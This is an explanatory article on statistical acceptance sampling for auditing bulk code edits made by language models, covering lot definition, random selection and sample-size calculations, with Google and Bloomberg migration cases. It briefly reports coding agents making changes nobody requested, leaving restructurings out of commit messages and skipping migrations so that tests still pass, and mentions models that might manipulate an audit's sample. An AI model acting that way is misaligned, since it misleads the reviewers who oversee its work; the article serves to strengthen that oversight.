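# Statistical sampling audits of language-model bulk edits

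## Bulk edits by language models and the practice of inspecting a sample

A bulk edit is one intended change that a language model applies at many places in a codebase. It might replace a retired function wherever programs call it, or widen a number format wherever an identifier uses it. In a sampling audit, a reviewer carefully reads a random sample of the edited places and uses the result to decide whether to accept the whole set. Manufacturers have judged batches of goods this way since the 1920s and call it acceptance sampling. Software teams mostly have not used it, and for a long time they had little reason to, because their bulk-editing tools allowed a kind of check that took less work.

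### One rule, or a fresh decision at every site

Those older tools are deterministic. An engineer writes a rule such as "where the code looks like this, change it to that", and a program applies it wherever it matches. Google has run such edits across its shared repository for years. Wright reports in *Large-Scale Changes* that they routinely change hundreds of thousands of references, and that the largest change millions. Wright also reports that owners of the affected projects trusted the infrastructure teams too much and often gave the edits only a cursory look. Google therefore began sending most of them to a "global approver", one person who knows what the rule should produce. The approver uses pattern-matching tools to approve every piece that looks as expected, and reads by hand only the anomalies caused by merge conflicts or tool malfunctions.

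Inspecting a sample is sensible when a single rule produces every edit, because checking the rule and a few of its outputs covers most of what can go wrong. The rule may still mishandle a kind of case its author didn't anticipate, but it will mishandle every such case in the same way, so once someone notices the error, a search can find the rest.

A language model gets an instruction in English and a stretch of code, and it generates the edit anew at every site, a site being one place that the bulk edit changes or should have changed. The edits at any two sites share an instruction, but not necessarily anything else. Teams accept this because the model can handle code that no rule covers. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) explain in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that their deterministic tools did less well on the migrations they had in mind because the clues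 in the surrounding code and the changes needed varied too much to write down as a transformation. Language models therefore get the jobs where context matters most, and where a correct edit in one file is weak evidence that the next is correct.

### Google's identifier migration

The best-documented case comes from Google's advertising business, which had numbered its users, merchants and campaigns with 32-bit integers. These go no higher than 2,147,483,647, and the business was on course to run out, so it set out to move each kind of identifier to 64 bits. Developers had spent about two years converting one identifier by hand. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model then did much of the work for 39 more.

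Their teaching example, an imaginary toy shop, shows why search-and-replace was not enough. One line in the shop's code passes a toy's identifier to a function together with the number 31, the position of the top bit in a 32-bit integer. After the migration, the number must be 63. If it is left at 31, the program still compiles, but the function reads the wrong bit. A text search for the identifier's name finds the line but doesn't show that the 31 needs to change.

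The pipeline ran every night, starting with Kythe, Google's index of code references. The system took one identifier and collected every direct reference to it, then the references to those references, up to five steps away. (Nikolov and colleagues, describing the same project, give three steps.) The search was deliberately broad and returned many lines that needed no change, though it could still miss a reference more than five steps away. Simple automatic classifiers then sorted the results. Some locations certainly needed migrating, some were certainly irrelevant, and others involved the identifier but did not clearly fit either group. A developer sorted the rest by hand.

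For the certain and the possible cases, the system gave the model the entire file with a note of the suggested lines. The model, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further on its own code, was free to edit anywhere in the file. It made three attempts at each file, and the system chose at random among the successful ones. A series of checks decided whether an edit could go forward, with the cheapest first:

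1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changed something other than whitespace.
3. The file still parsed as valid code, and its parsed structure differed from the original.
4. The model, given the file before and after, answered that the change had been necessary.
5. The code compiled.
6. The regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, passed.

If an edit failed any check, the file went to a developer for manual migration. Files that passed were grouped into a "code change", a bundle that developers submit together. A developer then looked through every bundle, made any necessary corrections, and sent it to the code's owners for final approval.

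Over twelve months, three developers submitted 595 of these code changes. The model alone wrote 214 of them (36%), people edited the model's first version in 229 (38%), and people wrote the remaining 152 (26%) without the model. On the owners' side, 306 reviewers in 149 teams reviewed the changes.

Ziftci and colleagues also report 93,574 "edits", which is a sum of Levenshtein distances, not a count of sites. The Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old text into the new. Replacing a test value of 1 with a thirteen-digit number therefore adds about a dozen to the total but changes only one site. Adding up the modified files listed for each identifier gives about 2,100, which is a better indication of the scale.

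A developer and then an owner looked at every change, so this was full inspection, the standard against which any sampling scheme has to be judged. Of the 443 changes that began with the model, people altered 229, a little over half, even though the changes had already compiled and passed the tests. Not every alteration corrected a mistake, but Nikolov and colleagues say that in most cases a person had to revert at least some of the model's work because it was wrong or unnecessary.

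"A little over half" is a share of bundles, so it can't be read as a defect rate for individual edits. The totals don't distinguish a bundle with forty good edits and one bad one from a bundle with forty bad ones.

### Why the outputs varied

Ziftci and colleagues used the same version of the model throughout and set its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word or fragment of code; at zero, the model should always pick the most likely one. Identical inputs still produced different edits on different runs. The developers had mixed feelings about this. Rerunning a failed file sometimes gave a good result, but they could not tell how many times to try before giving up and doing the work themselves.

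The paper treats the variation as a fact about language models and does not trace its cause. One common cause is rounding error in the machines that serve the model. They add up long series of rounded numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on which other requests they are handling at that moment. A different order gives a slightly different rounding error, which can change the choice between two nearly tied continuations and, with it, everything the model writes afterwards. Google's pipeline added further variation by picking at random among the successful attempts.

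*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers first used a model to sort software packages into types, each with its own migration recipe. The model could assign the same package to different types on different runs, so they replaced it with a lookup table. In their C++ campaign, the model only extracted the contents of each old build file into a structured record, and fixed templates wrote the new file from that record. Repairing a template corrects its error for every repository, but the model can still make an extraction error in one repository and not in another.

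Run-to-run variation is the conspicuous part of the problem, but probably not the important part. Suppose a model were perfectly repeatable, so that the same file always produced the same edit. It would still meet a different file at each site. Repeatability guarantees the same output for the same input, whereas a rewriting rule guarantees the same treatment for every place that matches a pattern. Only the second guarantee lets a reviewer reason from a few outputs to the rest. (None of this makes a model's mistakes independent of each other. One misleading instruction can produce the same mistake at hundreds of similar sites.)

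### Full review at present volumes

Google was able to have 306 people review 595 changes over a year. Volumes have since grown. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes him alongside a 2025 estimate of 20% to 30% for some repositories at Microsoft, and rightly warns that the two firms were measuring different things.

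The two campaigns of Corchero and colleagues at Bloomberg produced 2,333 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or refuse. At least two months after the requests were opened, 729 (31%) had been merged, and maintainers had made no decision on most of the others. Some neglect was to be expected because these were low-priority migrations, but the engineers concluded that generating the changes was the easier part, and that the effort of reviewing, testing and deploying them held the work back. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step software tasks with a language model. Most said that agents lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

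The often-cited figure that 61% of agents' pull requests get no review comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough mark of popularity, and found no recorded review on 20,621 of them. When there was a review, usually only other AI agents had done it. Humans left a visible trace on only 16% of all the pull requests.

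The figure counts a pull request as unreviewed even if a maintainer read it and merged it without a comment, as Duma and colleagues point out. It is also weak evidence about whether people neglect agents' work in particular. In the repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. The overall figure is high because of the other repositories, where the share for agents is about 74%, by subtraction.

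*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) differs on that comparison, finding that agents' pull requests get less review than people's, though the gap is closing. That finding is based on rates calculated within each project and then averaged, so that a few huge repositories do not dominate the result. Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, the share of agents' pull requests without review was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, it was between 8% and 14%. Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, is the closest of these to a typical bulk edit. Whichever study is nearer the truth, it would be unwise to assume that someone reads every change.

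### Acceptance sampling

Telephone equipment posed a similar difficulty a century ago. Western Electric, the sister company of Bell Telephone Laboratories, made parts in quantities too large to inspect cheaply one by one. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked at Bell Laboratories, used probability theory in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) to work out how little inspection would still protect the buyer. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) turned the method into tables that a factory could apply directly, and dated the underlying ideas to 1924 and 1927.

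One of their worked examples concerns batches of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants a batch with 3% defective pieces to slip through no more than one time in ten. The inspector examines 170 pieces and accepts the batch if at most two are defective; otherwise the inspector goes through the other 830 as well. If the factory normally runs at 0.45% defective, this comes to about 205 inspected pieces per batch on average, instead of 1,000. (How to arrive at numbers like 170 and two is a matter for the section on sample size.)

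The Second World War spread the practice. Before the war, US government inspectors checked every item of military goods, according to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994). The Army published sampling tables in 1942, and the military got better products with far fewer inspectors. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* uses ammunition as a simple example of why sampling is needed. Testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but if none were tested, some would fail in battle. Bell Laboratories staff were heavily involved in the wartime plans, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). Those plans grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105, which went through five versions between 1950 and 1989. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) follows the standard to its cancellation in 1995 and describes the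 civilian standards that replaced it.

The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). This third edition appeared in January 2026 and replaced the 1999 edition. It includes rules for switching to stricter or lighter inspection as results come in. The standard covers maintenance, records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so it is reasonable to apply the method to paperwork or code.

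Military contracts used to state an "acceptable quality level", and a sampling plan might accept a batch with three defects in the sample but reject it with four. Richter and Lorber describe how Congress and the public came to believe that the Pentagon was willing to pay for defective goods. In 1987 the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered these levels removed from military specifications and required plans that accept a batch only if the sample contains no defects. Contractors and government inspectors had little guidance on how to use those plans, and they often went back to checking every item, at great expense. A software team that writes down a tolerable rate of broken edits should expect the same objection, even if its current practice lets more of them through.

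### Lot, sample and random selection

A lot is a fixed set of items, here edits, that people accept or reject together. A sample is the part of the lot that an inspector examines. A defect is an edit that fails a written criterion of correctness, and the defect rate is the share of edits in the lot that are defective. If 200 of the 10,000 edits in a lot are wrong, the defect rate is 2%, but nobody knows this rate when the inspection begins.

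Random selection means choosing the items to inspect by chance alone. Dodge and Romig describe mixing numbered chips in a bowl, one for each piece in the lot, and drawing some out. For code, a list of all the sites and a random number generator do the same job. Reading the first hundred edits is not a substitute, since they may all come from one directory. Reading the hundred that look most dangerous may be a good way to find bugs, but the inspector can't infer anything definite from them about the other 9,900. When every site has the same chance of selection, the defect rate in the sample will tend to be close to the rate in the lot, and the inspector can use probability theory to calculate how close it is likely to be.

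The method relies on the inspector choosing the sample at random. The model's errors don't need to be random, so the method would work just as well on a model that always gave the same output for the same input.

In 2026, *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, proposed using these methods for coding agents. It starts from the 61% figure and a habit familiar to many developers, who read the changes to payment code, skim a few others, and merge the rest if the tests pass. A team that works this way does not know what share of defects it catches, and would not notice if the defect rate doubled. The post proposes treating the output of one agent workflow, such as a week's routine dependency updates, as a lot. The team agrees in advance on a tolerable defect rate and inspects a random sample. If too many of the sampled changes are defective, the team rejects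 the lot and a person reviews the rest.

The criticism of the habit is right, and the case for applying the method to bulk edits is mostly convincing, but the method suits a steady stream of similar work better than a migration, which may happen only once. ISO describes its standard as designed for a series of lots from a single process or supplier, and the rules for switching between lighter and stricter inspection depend on a record of earlier lots. For a single bulk edit, the older Bell Laboratories approach is more useful, since it limits the chance of accepting one particular bad lot.

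### Judging a lot and catching bugs

Ordinary code review aims to find and fix defects in a change before they do harm. Sampling is very bad at that. In the hypothetical lot of 10,000 sites with 200 defects, an inspector who reads 100 sites at random will find two defects on average, and fixing those leaves 198. Sampling is useful because the defects it finds are evidence about the 9,900 edits that nobody has read.

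Repairing the sampled defects and merging the rest is therefore the wrong response to a bad sample. Dodge and Romig use the number of defects in the sample to decide what happens to the whole lot, not to estimate its quality, and NIST likewise gives that decision as the main purpose of such sampling. The post on tianpan.co describes the aim slightly differently, as judging "the process that produced the lot". That aim suits a workflow that runs every week. In a migration, reviewers need to judge the set of edits about to enter the codebase, and the model and its prompt matter only if somebody intends to use them again.

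Under either aim, automatic checks should still cover every site, since a machine can compile and test all 10,000 with little effort. The sample would replace the labor-intensive step in Google's pipeline, where people review every change that has passed those checks. Dodge and Romig told their readers that anyone who adopts sampling gives up the assurance that each piece conforms. They thought sampling might not be appropriate when a characteristic is vital to how a product works and inspecting every piece is feasible. A bulk edit to password-checking code at sixty sites meets both conditions, so a person should read all of it.

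## Defining what is sampled: the lot, the site and the defect

A sampling plan consists of two numbers, written (n, c). The inspector draws n items at random and rejects the lot if more than c of them are defective, as NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* explains. Before calculating these numbers, a team has to decide what an item is, which items belong to the lot, and what makes an item defective. None of this is obvious for bulk edits, and a team that waits until it has seen the results can choose definitions that produce almost any defect rate.

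### The hypothetical lot

Every calculation from here on uses the hypothetical lot of 10,000 edited sites, with 20 sites in each of 500 files. Suppose the edit replaces a retired function, which returned an empty value on failure, with one that raises an error. Of these sites, 8,000 are plain calls. Another 1,500 are in error-handling code, where the difference between an empty value and a raised error matters most. A further 450 are in concurrent code, in which several tasks run at once and can interfere with each other, and the last 50 are in payment or login code. Unless stated otherwise, 200 of the edits are wrong, as before.

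### Sites, hunks, files and pull requests

The item could be a single site, a diff hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines that a comparison tool displays together), a file or an entire pull request. Suppose the hypothetical lot forms 8,000 hunks, because some edits are close enough to share one, and 50 pull requests of ten files each. The table gives the share of defective items when the same 200 wrong edits are distributed in two ways. In the first, they are in 200 different files and hunks, with four of those files in every pull request. In the second, they fill all ten files of a single pull request.

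| Item | Number in the hypothetical lot | Defects spread over 200 files | Defects filling ten files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Hunk | 8,000 | 2.5% | 2% |
| File | 500 | 40% | 2% |
| Pull request | 50 | 100% | 2% |

All of these figures are correct, so a rule such as "at most 5% defective" is ambiguous unless it names the unit. Real results also depend on what is counted. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on moving 20 entire open-source projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Of the 340 attempts that actually replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed behavioural checks, but only 26% passed all of them.

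Pull requests are a particularly bad unit because their size depends on how the edits are grouped. In the Google migration, Ziftci and colleagues list one identifier whose 418 modified files were split into 39 code changes, and another whose 392 files were split into 185. If the model had made the same number of mistakes per file for both, a much larger share of the first identifier's changes would have been defective.

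The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of MIL-STD-105, allows the unit of inspection to be an article, a pair, a length or an operation. This unit need not be the unit of purchase or shipment, so a team can merge by pull request and inspect by site. The site is usually the better unit to inspect because the model has to get one thing right at each site, and a reviewer can judge it with a yes or a no.

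It does cost more reading. A hundred random sites from the hypothetical lot would fall in about 91 different files, and the reviewer would have to understand each one. Five complete files also contain a hundred sites and take much less effort. But if the defects fill ten files, five random files will miss all of them about nine times in ten, whereas a hundred random sites will miss them about 13% of the time. (The section on defects that share a cause returns to this.)

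### One model version, one prompt, one task

Under the Department of Defense's rules, a lot should, as far as practicable, consist of units of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. *MIL-R-48233A(MI)*, an American military specification, is stricter and requires one manufacturer, one unchanged process and the same revision of the drawings. In a bulk edit, the model version and its settings correspond to the process, and the prompt corresponds to the drawings.

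A random sample from a mixed lot still gives a fair estimate of the overall defect rate, but the verdict applies to the whole lot and may not suit every part of it. Suppose one model version made 9,000 of the edits and got 1% wrong, and a later version made the other 1,000 and got 11% wrong. Together they made 200 defective edits, or 2% of the lot. If the team accepts the lot, it merges the later version's edits despite their 11% defect rate. If it rejects the lot, people reread 9,000 edits that are mostly fine. Splitting the edits into two lots would allow a separate verdict on each, but would require a second sample.

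The team also has to freeze the lot before anyone draws a sample. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, labels each saved state (a commit) with a hash, a string computed from its contents, so any later change produces a different hash. Recording the hashes of the commits before and after the bulk edit fixes the exact diff. Otherwise, someone could tidy up the sampled edits before the inspection, perhaps with good intentions, and the sample would no longer resemble the rest of the lot.

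Freezing the lot is awkward. Google's pipeline ran nightly and developers submitted its changes over many sessions, so there was never one finished diff to sample. A team that wants a single diff must hold edits back until the lot is complete, while colleagues keep changing the same files. Smaller lots shorten the wait. If a person alters a site after the freeze, for example to resolve a merge conflict, the sample no longer covers that site and someone should review it separately.

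### This diff or this generator

A frozen diff contains a fixed number of wrong edits, 200 in the hypothetical lot, and a random sample gives an estimate of that number. The model's error rate on such edits with this prompt is a different quantity, because it covers every diff the model might have produced.

Running the model again provides evidence only about the error rate. Suppose a reviewer doubts the edit at one site, reruns the prompt there and gets a correct edit. The doubtful edit is still in the diff and is no better than it was. Nor is it proof of correctness if two runs agree, since a model that misreads the instruction may misread it the same way every time. (Sites where the runs disagree are still a sensible place to hunt for bugs.)

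If a model's errors were independent, the distinction between the model's error rate and the lot's would hardly matter for a large lot. A model with a 2% error rate would usually leave between 170 and 230 defects among 10,000 edits. But errors can share a cause, and one run may mishandle a whole class of sites that the next run gets right. So when a team rejects a lot, improves the prompt and runs the model again, it has a new lot and needs a new sample. Under the military specification, too, a sample represents only the units from which the inspector drew it, not any earlier or later quantity.

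### Missed sites and unrequested changes

The sampling frame is the complete list of units from which the inspector draws the sample. A frame that lists only the edited sites omits every site that the model should have changed and didn't, so no sample drawn from it, however large, can include those sites.

Auditors have the same difficulty with company accounts. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of American public companies, says that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books.

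Omissions seem to be common when agents must find the places to change themselves. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, gave agents 170 refactoring tasks from real projects. The 90th percentile for the number of files changed was about 20 in the original developers' solutions and about 10 in attempts by the two models they examined closely. The agents often edited the core files correctly but missed more distant call sites, configuration files and test data. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 100 failures among 331 instructions, of which 94 involved something missing and 6 were bad implementations. Newer models have overtaken the ones Shi and colleagues tested, and a bulk edit that starts from a list of sites should miss fewer places, mostly ones the list left out.

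Tests do not detect a skipped migration when the old code still works. As Hong and colleagues point out, a repository that an agent returns unchanged passes every behavioural test, and in 30 of their 520 runs the agent preserved behaviour by skipping the migration. In the hypothetical lot, the team could delete the retired function so that the compiler reports an error for any direct call that remains. This would not catch calls that a program makes through a name stored in a text string or a configuration file.

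The remedy is a second frame. The team searches the pre-edit commit for anything that might refer to the retired function, then removes the 10,000 edited sites from the results. Suppose 4,000 results remain. A reviewer draws a random sample of them and decides whether the model should have changed each one.

Lawyers do something similar to check what they missed when searching a company's files for evidence. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes this check, called an elusion test, as reviewing a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant. In one American case on FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 such documents contained two relevant ones.

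If 1% of the 4,000 hypothetical references should have changed, the model missed 40 sites. Reporting the count is better than reporting the percentage, because a broader search would add thousands of irrelevant references and lower the percentage without fixing anything. The team also shouldn't average the 1% with the 2% defect rate among the edits, because the two percentages have different denominators.

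The search also needs to differ from the one that produced the model's list of sites, or it will miss the same sites. For example, checking Google's list with another five-step search would never find a reference six steps away.

Models also change things that nobody asked them to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs and asked models to repair them. One bug needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same five tests. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third. These were bug fixes in functions of about ten lines, so the amounts may not carry over to bulk edits, but models probably make unrequested changes there too. Agents don't always report such changes. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that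 36.6% of agents' restructurings were in commits whose messages did not mention any restructuring.

Unrequested changes are easier to handle than omissions because the diff contains all of them. A script can set aside every changed line that does not match a listed site. The team can then revert those lines or read them all before it freezes the lot.

### What counts as a defect

The team should write down what makes an edit defective before anyone reviews the edits. In the hypothetical lot, an edit could count as defective if it fails to make the requested replacement correctly, or if the code at that site can now behave differently in a way the task did not call for. Examples help reviewers apply this definition consistently. One would be an error-handling site that still checks for an empty value, which the new function never returns, so the fallback code never runs.

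The Department of Defense sorts defects into three classes by severity. Critical defects endanger people or are likely to stop a major item, such as a ship, from doing its job. Major defects are likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable, and minor defects have little bearing on use. In code, a critical defect might let a stranger log in or charge a customer twice. A major one would make the program do the wrong thing in a situation that can arise in practice, and a minor one might be a comment that still names the old function. The standard allows a different tolerable rate for each class, so a team can be strict about major defects without rejecting a lot over minor ones. The 200 defects in the hypothetical lot are all critical or major.

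A defect's severity depends on what the edit does, and the surrounding code is only a hint. For example, an edit to an ordinary function call can introduce a critical defect, while the worst problem with an edit to login code may be a stale comment.

Reviewers will also find edits they can't judge, perhaps because the code has no documentation and its author has left. AUASB, the Australian auditing standards board, requires auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can't apply the planned check or a suitable alternative. This rule makes sense for edits too, because a model is probably most likely to go wrong in code that also confuses reviewers. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 edits and finds two wrong and five impossible to judge. The defect rate is 2% if the five count as correct and 7% if they count as defects. For some audit tests, the American standard lets auditors leave items unexamined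 if counting them as wrong would not change the conclusion. If it would, a second reviewer should look at the edits, or someone should write a test that shows whether they are correct. Any edit that is still unclear after that counts as a defect.

Errors that the compiler or the tests catch should not count. The team repairs or removes whatever fails those checks before it freezes the lot, so the sample gives an estimate of the defects that survive, and there can be many. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, 88 migrations passed both the audit of whether the migration had happened and every fixed test, with more than 6,000 checks per project on average. Six other agents then spent an hour each looking for differences from the original program, and they found at least one difference in 60 of the 88 migrations. A single wrong behaviour is enough for a whole project to be counted among the 60,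 so the result does not mean that most individual edits were bad.

### Drawing the sample

With the lot frozen, the draw takes a few minutes:

1. List all the sites in a fixed order, for example by file name and then line number, and number them from 1 to 10,000.
2. Obtain a seed, the starting number from which a pseudo-random number generator computes its whole sequence.
3. Run the generator and take the first n different site numbers.
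4. Publish the seed, the list and the program, so that anyone can repeat the draw and get the same sites.

The seed must come after the freeze, because anyone who knows it earlier can work out which sites the inspector will read. It should also come from a source that the team named in advance, such as a roll of dice in front of witnesses. Otherwise someone could try ten seeds and publish the one with the most convenient sample, and the draw would be perfectly repeatable without being random. (The section on defects placed on purpose considers people and models that try to manipulate the draw.)

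The reviewer then reads every site on the list. AUASB permits a replacement only when the planned check does not apply to the selected item. If a numbered "site" is a duplicate entry, the reviewer can move on to the next number. A nine-hundred-line function stays in the sample even if it is tedious to read.

Language models are bad at picking sites at random, which is a reason not to have the model choose them, even if an agent is already running the rest of the process. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. Five other model families also picked certain numbers disproportionately often.

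Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. The least-chosen server came up 3.4% of the time with one model and 0.1% with the other two, instead of the expected 25%. If a model chose which sites in a bulk edit to inspect, a defect at a site it almost never picks would almost certainly go undetected.

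Models do somewhat better when they produce all the numbers in one answer, because each number can depend on the earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers at a time from each of 15 probability distributions, and the median model still passed the statistical test on only 7% of the distributions. When each number was requested separately, ten of the models passed on none. Gu and colleagues found that a list produced in one answer could look evenly spread and yet repeat itself every ten numbers.

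A model can nearly solve the problem by writing a program that calls a proper random number generator. But Gu and colleagues found that these programs usually set no seed, and that the environment then gave the same supposedly random results on every run. When models chose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones. An agent can therefore run the script as long as the seed comes from somewhere else.

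## How many edits to inspect for a given defect rate

The script that draws the sites needs a value for n, and the reviewer needs a value for c. The team can calculate both from the defect rate it wants to rule out and how sure it wants to be. The standard calculations assume that every site has the same chance of selection and that the inspector recognises every defect and never reports a false one. Real inspectors miss some defects and report some false ones, which changes the numbers.

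### The probability that a lot passes

Suppose a lot has N sites, D of them with defective edits, and the inspector reads n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, ignoring order. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample with exactly x defects combines x of the D defective edits with n − x of the N − D good ones, so there are C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) samples of that kind. Dividing the second number by the first gives the hypergeometric distribution:

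P(x) = C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

The lot passes if x is at most c, so the probability of acceptance is P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c). *Acceptance Sampling*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example with one defective item in a lot of 100 and the plan (25, 0). The lot passes if the defective item is among the 75 not inspected, which has a probability of 0.75.

When the lot is much larger than the sample, a simpler formula is nearly as good. Taking one edit out hardly changes the mix that remains, so each draw has about the same probability, p = D/N, of producing a defective edit. Any particular sequence of x defective and n − x good edits then has the probability pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and there are C(n, x) such sequences. The result is the binomial distribution:

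P(x) = C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The two formulas give nearly the same result once the lot is fairly large. For the plan (20, 0) and a lot with 5% defective items, the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives an acceptance probability of 35.5% if the lot has 1,000 items and 35.8% if it is infinitely large.

### Samples without a defect

If c = 0, only P(0) matters, and the binomial formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ. Let β be the consumer's risk, the probability of accepting a bad lot that the team is prepared to tolerate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to β and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

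n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

To exclude a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence, the team sets p to 0.01 and β to 0.05. The result is 298.07, so the inspector must read 299 edits and find them all correct. For the hypothetical lot of 10,000 sites, the exact calculation multiplies 9,900/10,000 by 9,899/9,999 and so on, with one fraction for each edit read, and the product first falls below 5% at the 294th. The binomial formula gives five more because it doesn't account for the slight rise in the defect rate among the unread edits each time the inspector reads a correct one.

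There is a shortcut. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so n inspections without a defect exclude a rate of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, for n above 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They were worried about colleagues who reported no deaths in a series of operations and concluded that the operation was safe. Reviewers of code can make the same mistake. A hundred correct edits in a row feel reassuring, but they exclude only a rate of about 3%, which in the hypothetical lot would be 300 defects. (Rates far below 1% are another matter, since excluding even 0.1% takes thousands of inspections.)

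"95% confidence" means that a lot with 1% or more defective edits would pass no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a lot that passes has a 95% probability of being good. Suppose a model always produced lots of 10,000 edits with 2% defects. The plan (299, 0) would reject nearly all of them, but about one in 460 would pass, and those lots would still have 2% defects.

### Lot size and the "review 10%" rule

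Many teams would find it more natural to read a fixed percentage of every bulk edit, such as 10%. The table compares that rule with the number of inspections each lot needs. In both cases, the team accepts the lot only if the sample has no defects.

| Sites in the hypothetical lot | Inspections needed to exclude 1% with 95% confidence | Share of the lot | Chance that a lot with 1% defects passes a 10% sample |
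|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% | practically nil |

Increasing the lot from 1,000 sites to 100,000 adds only 40 inspections, because the chance that n random draws all miss the defective edits depends on n and the defect rate. Lot size matters only when the sample is a noticeable fraction of the lot.

A flat 10% is therefore far too little for a small lot and more than necessary for a large one. With 10,000 sites, the team reads 1,000 edits when 294 would be enough, and if it accepts only samples with no defects, it will reject a lot with only ten defects about 65% of the time. Under this rule, splitting a lot also makes its edits more likely to pass. If the team divides the 10,000 sites into 100 lots of 100, each with one defect, and judges each lot separately, it still reads 1,000 edits, but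 on average 90 of the 100 lots pass.

According to *Statistical Quality Control*, before modern sampling plans factories commonly inspected 5%, 10% or 20% of each lot, in the mistaken belief that a constant percentage gave constant protection. The book calculates that under a 10% rule, lots with 4% defective items pass 81% of the time if they have 50 items, 65% with 100, 42% with 200 and under 2% with 1,000, so a producer of such goods would have a strong motive to ship them in small lots. DoD's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) instead uses tables based on probability. It aims to reject lots with 10% defects nine times out of ten, and its first sample is 32 items for lots of 151 to 400 and only 52 for lots above 100,000.

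### Operating characteristic curves

The sample size of 299 guarantees the plan's behaviour at only one defect rate. To see how often the plan would accept much better lots, a team needs the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the lot's true defect rate. Ideally, this probability would drop straight from 1 to 0 at the highest acceptable defect rate. Only full inspection achieves that. Under a sampling plan, the probability falls gradually as the defect rate rises.

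The table gives points on the curves of four sampling plans for the hypothetical lot. Each sample size is the smallest for which the risk of accepting a lot with 1% defective edits is at most 5%, according to the binomial formula. The probabilities come from the hypergeometric formula.

| Defects in the hypothetical lot | (299, 0) | (473, 1) | (628, 2) | (773, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 74% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
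| 20 (0.2%) | 54% | 76% | 87% | 94% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22% | 31% | 38% | 45% |
| 100 (1%) | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

All four plans protect the codebase about equally well against a lot with 1% defects, but they differ in how often they reject good lots. The plan (299, 0) rejects a lot with a 0.1% defect rate about 26% of the time, because a single defect in the sample is enough for rejection, whether the lot contains ten defects or a hundred. Allowing one defect in a larger sample cuts the false rejection rate to about 8%, and allowing three cuts it to half a percent.

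Zero is still a popular choice for c, though not always for a good reason. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes its use in plans made without statistics to "the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect".

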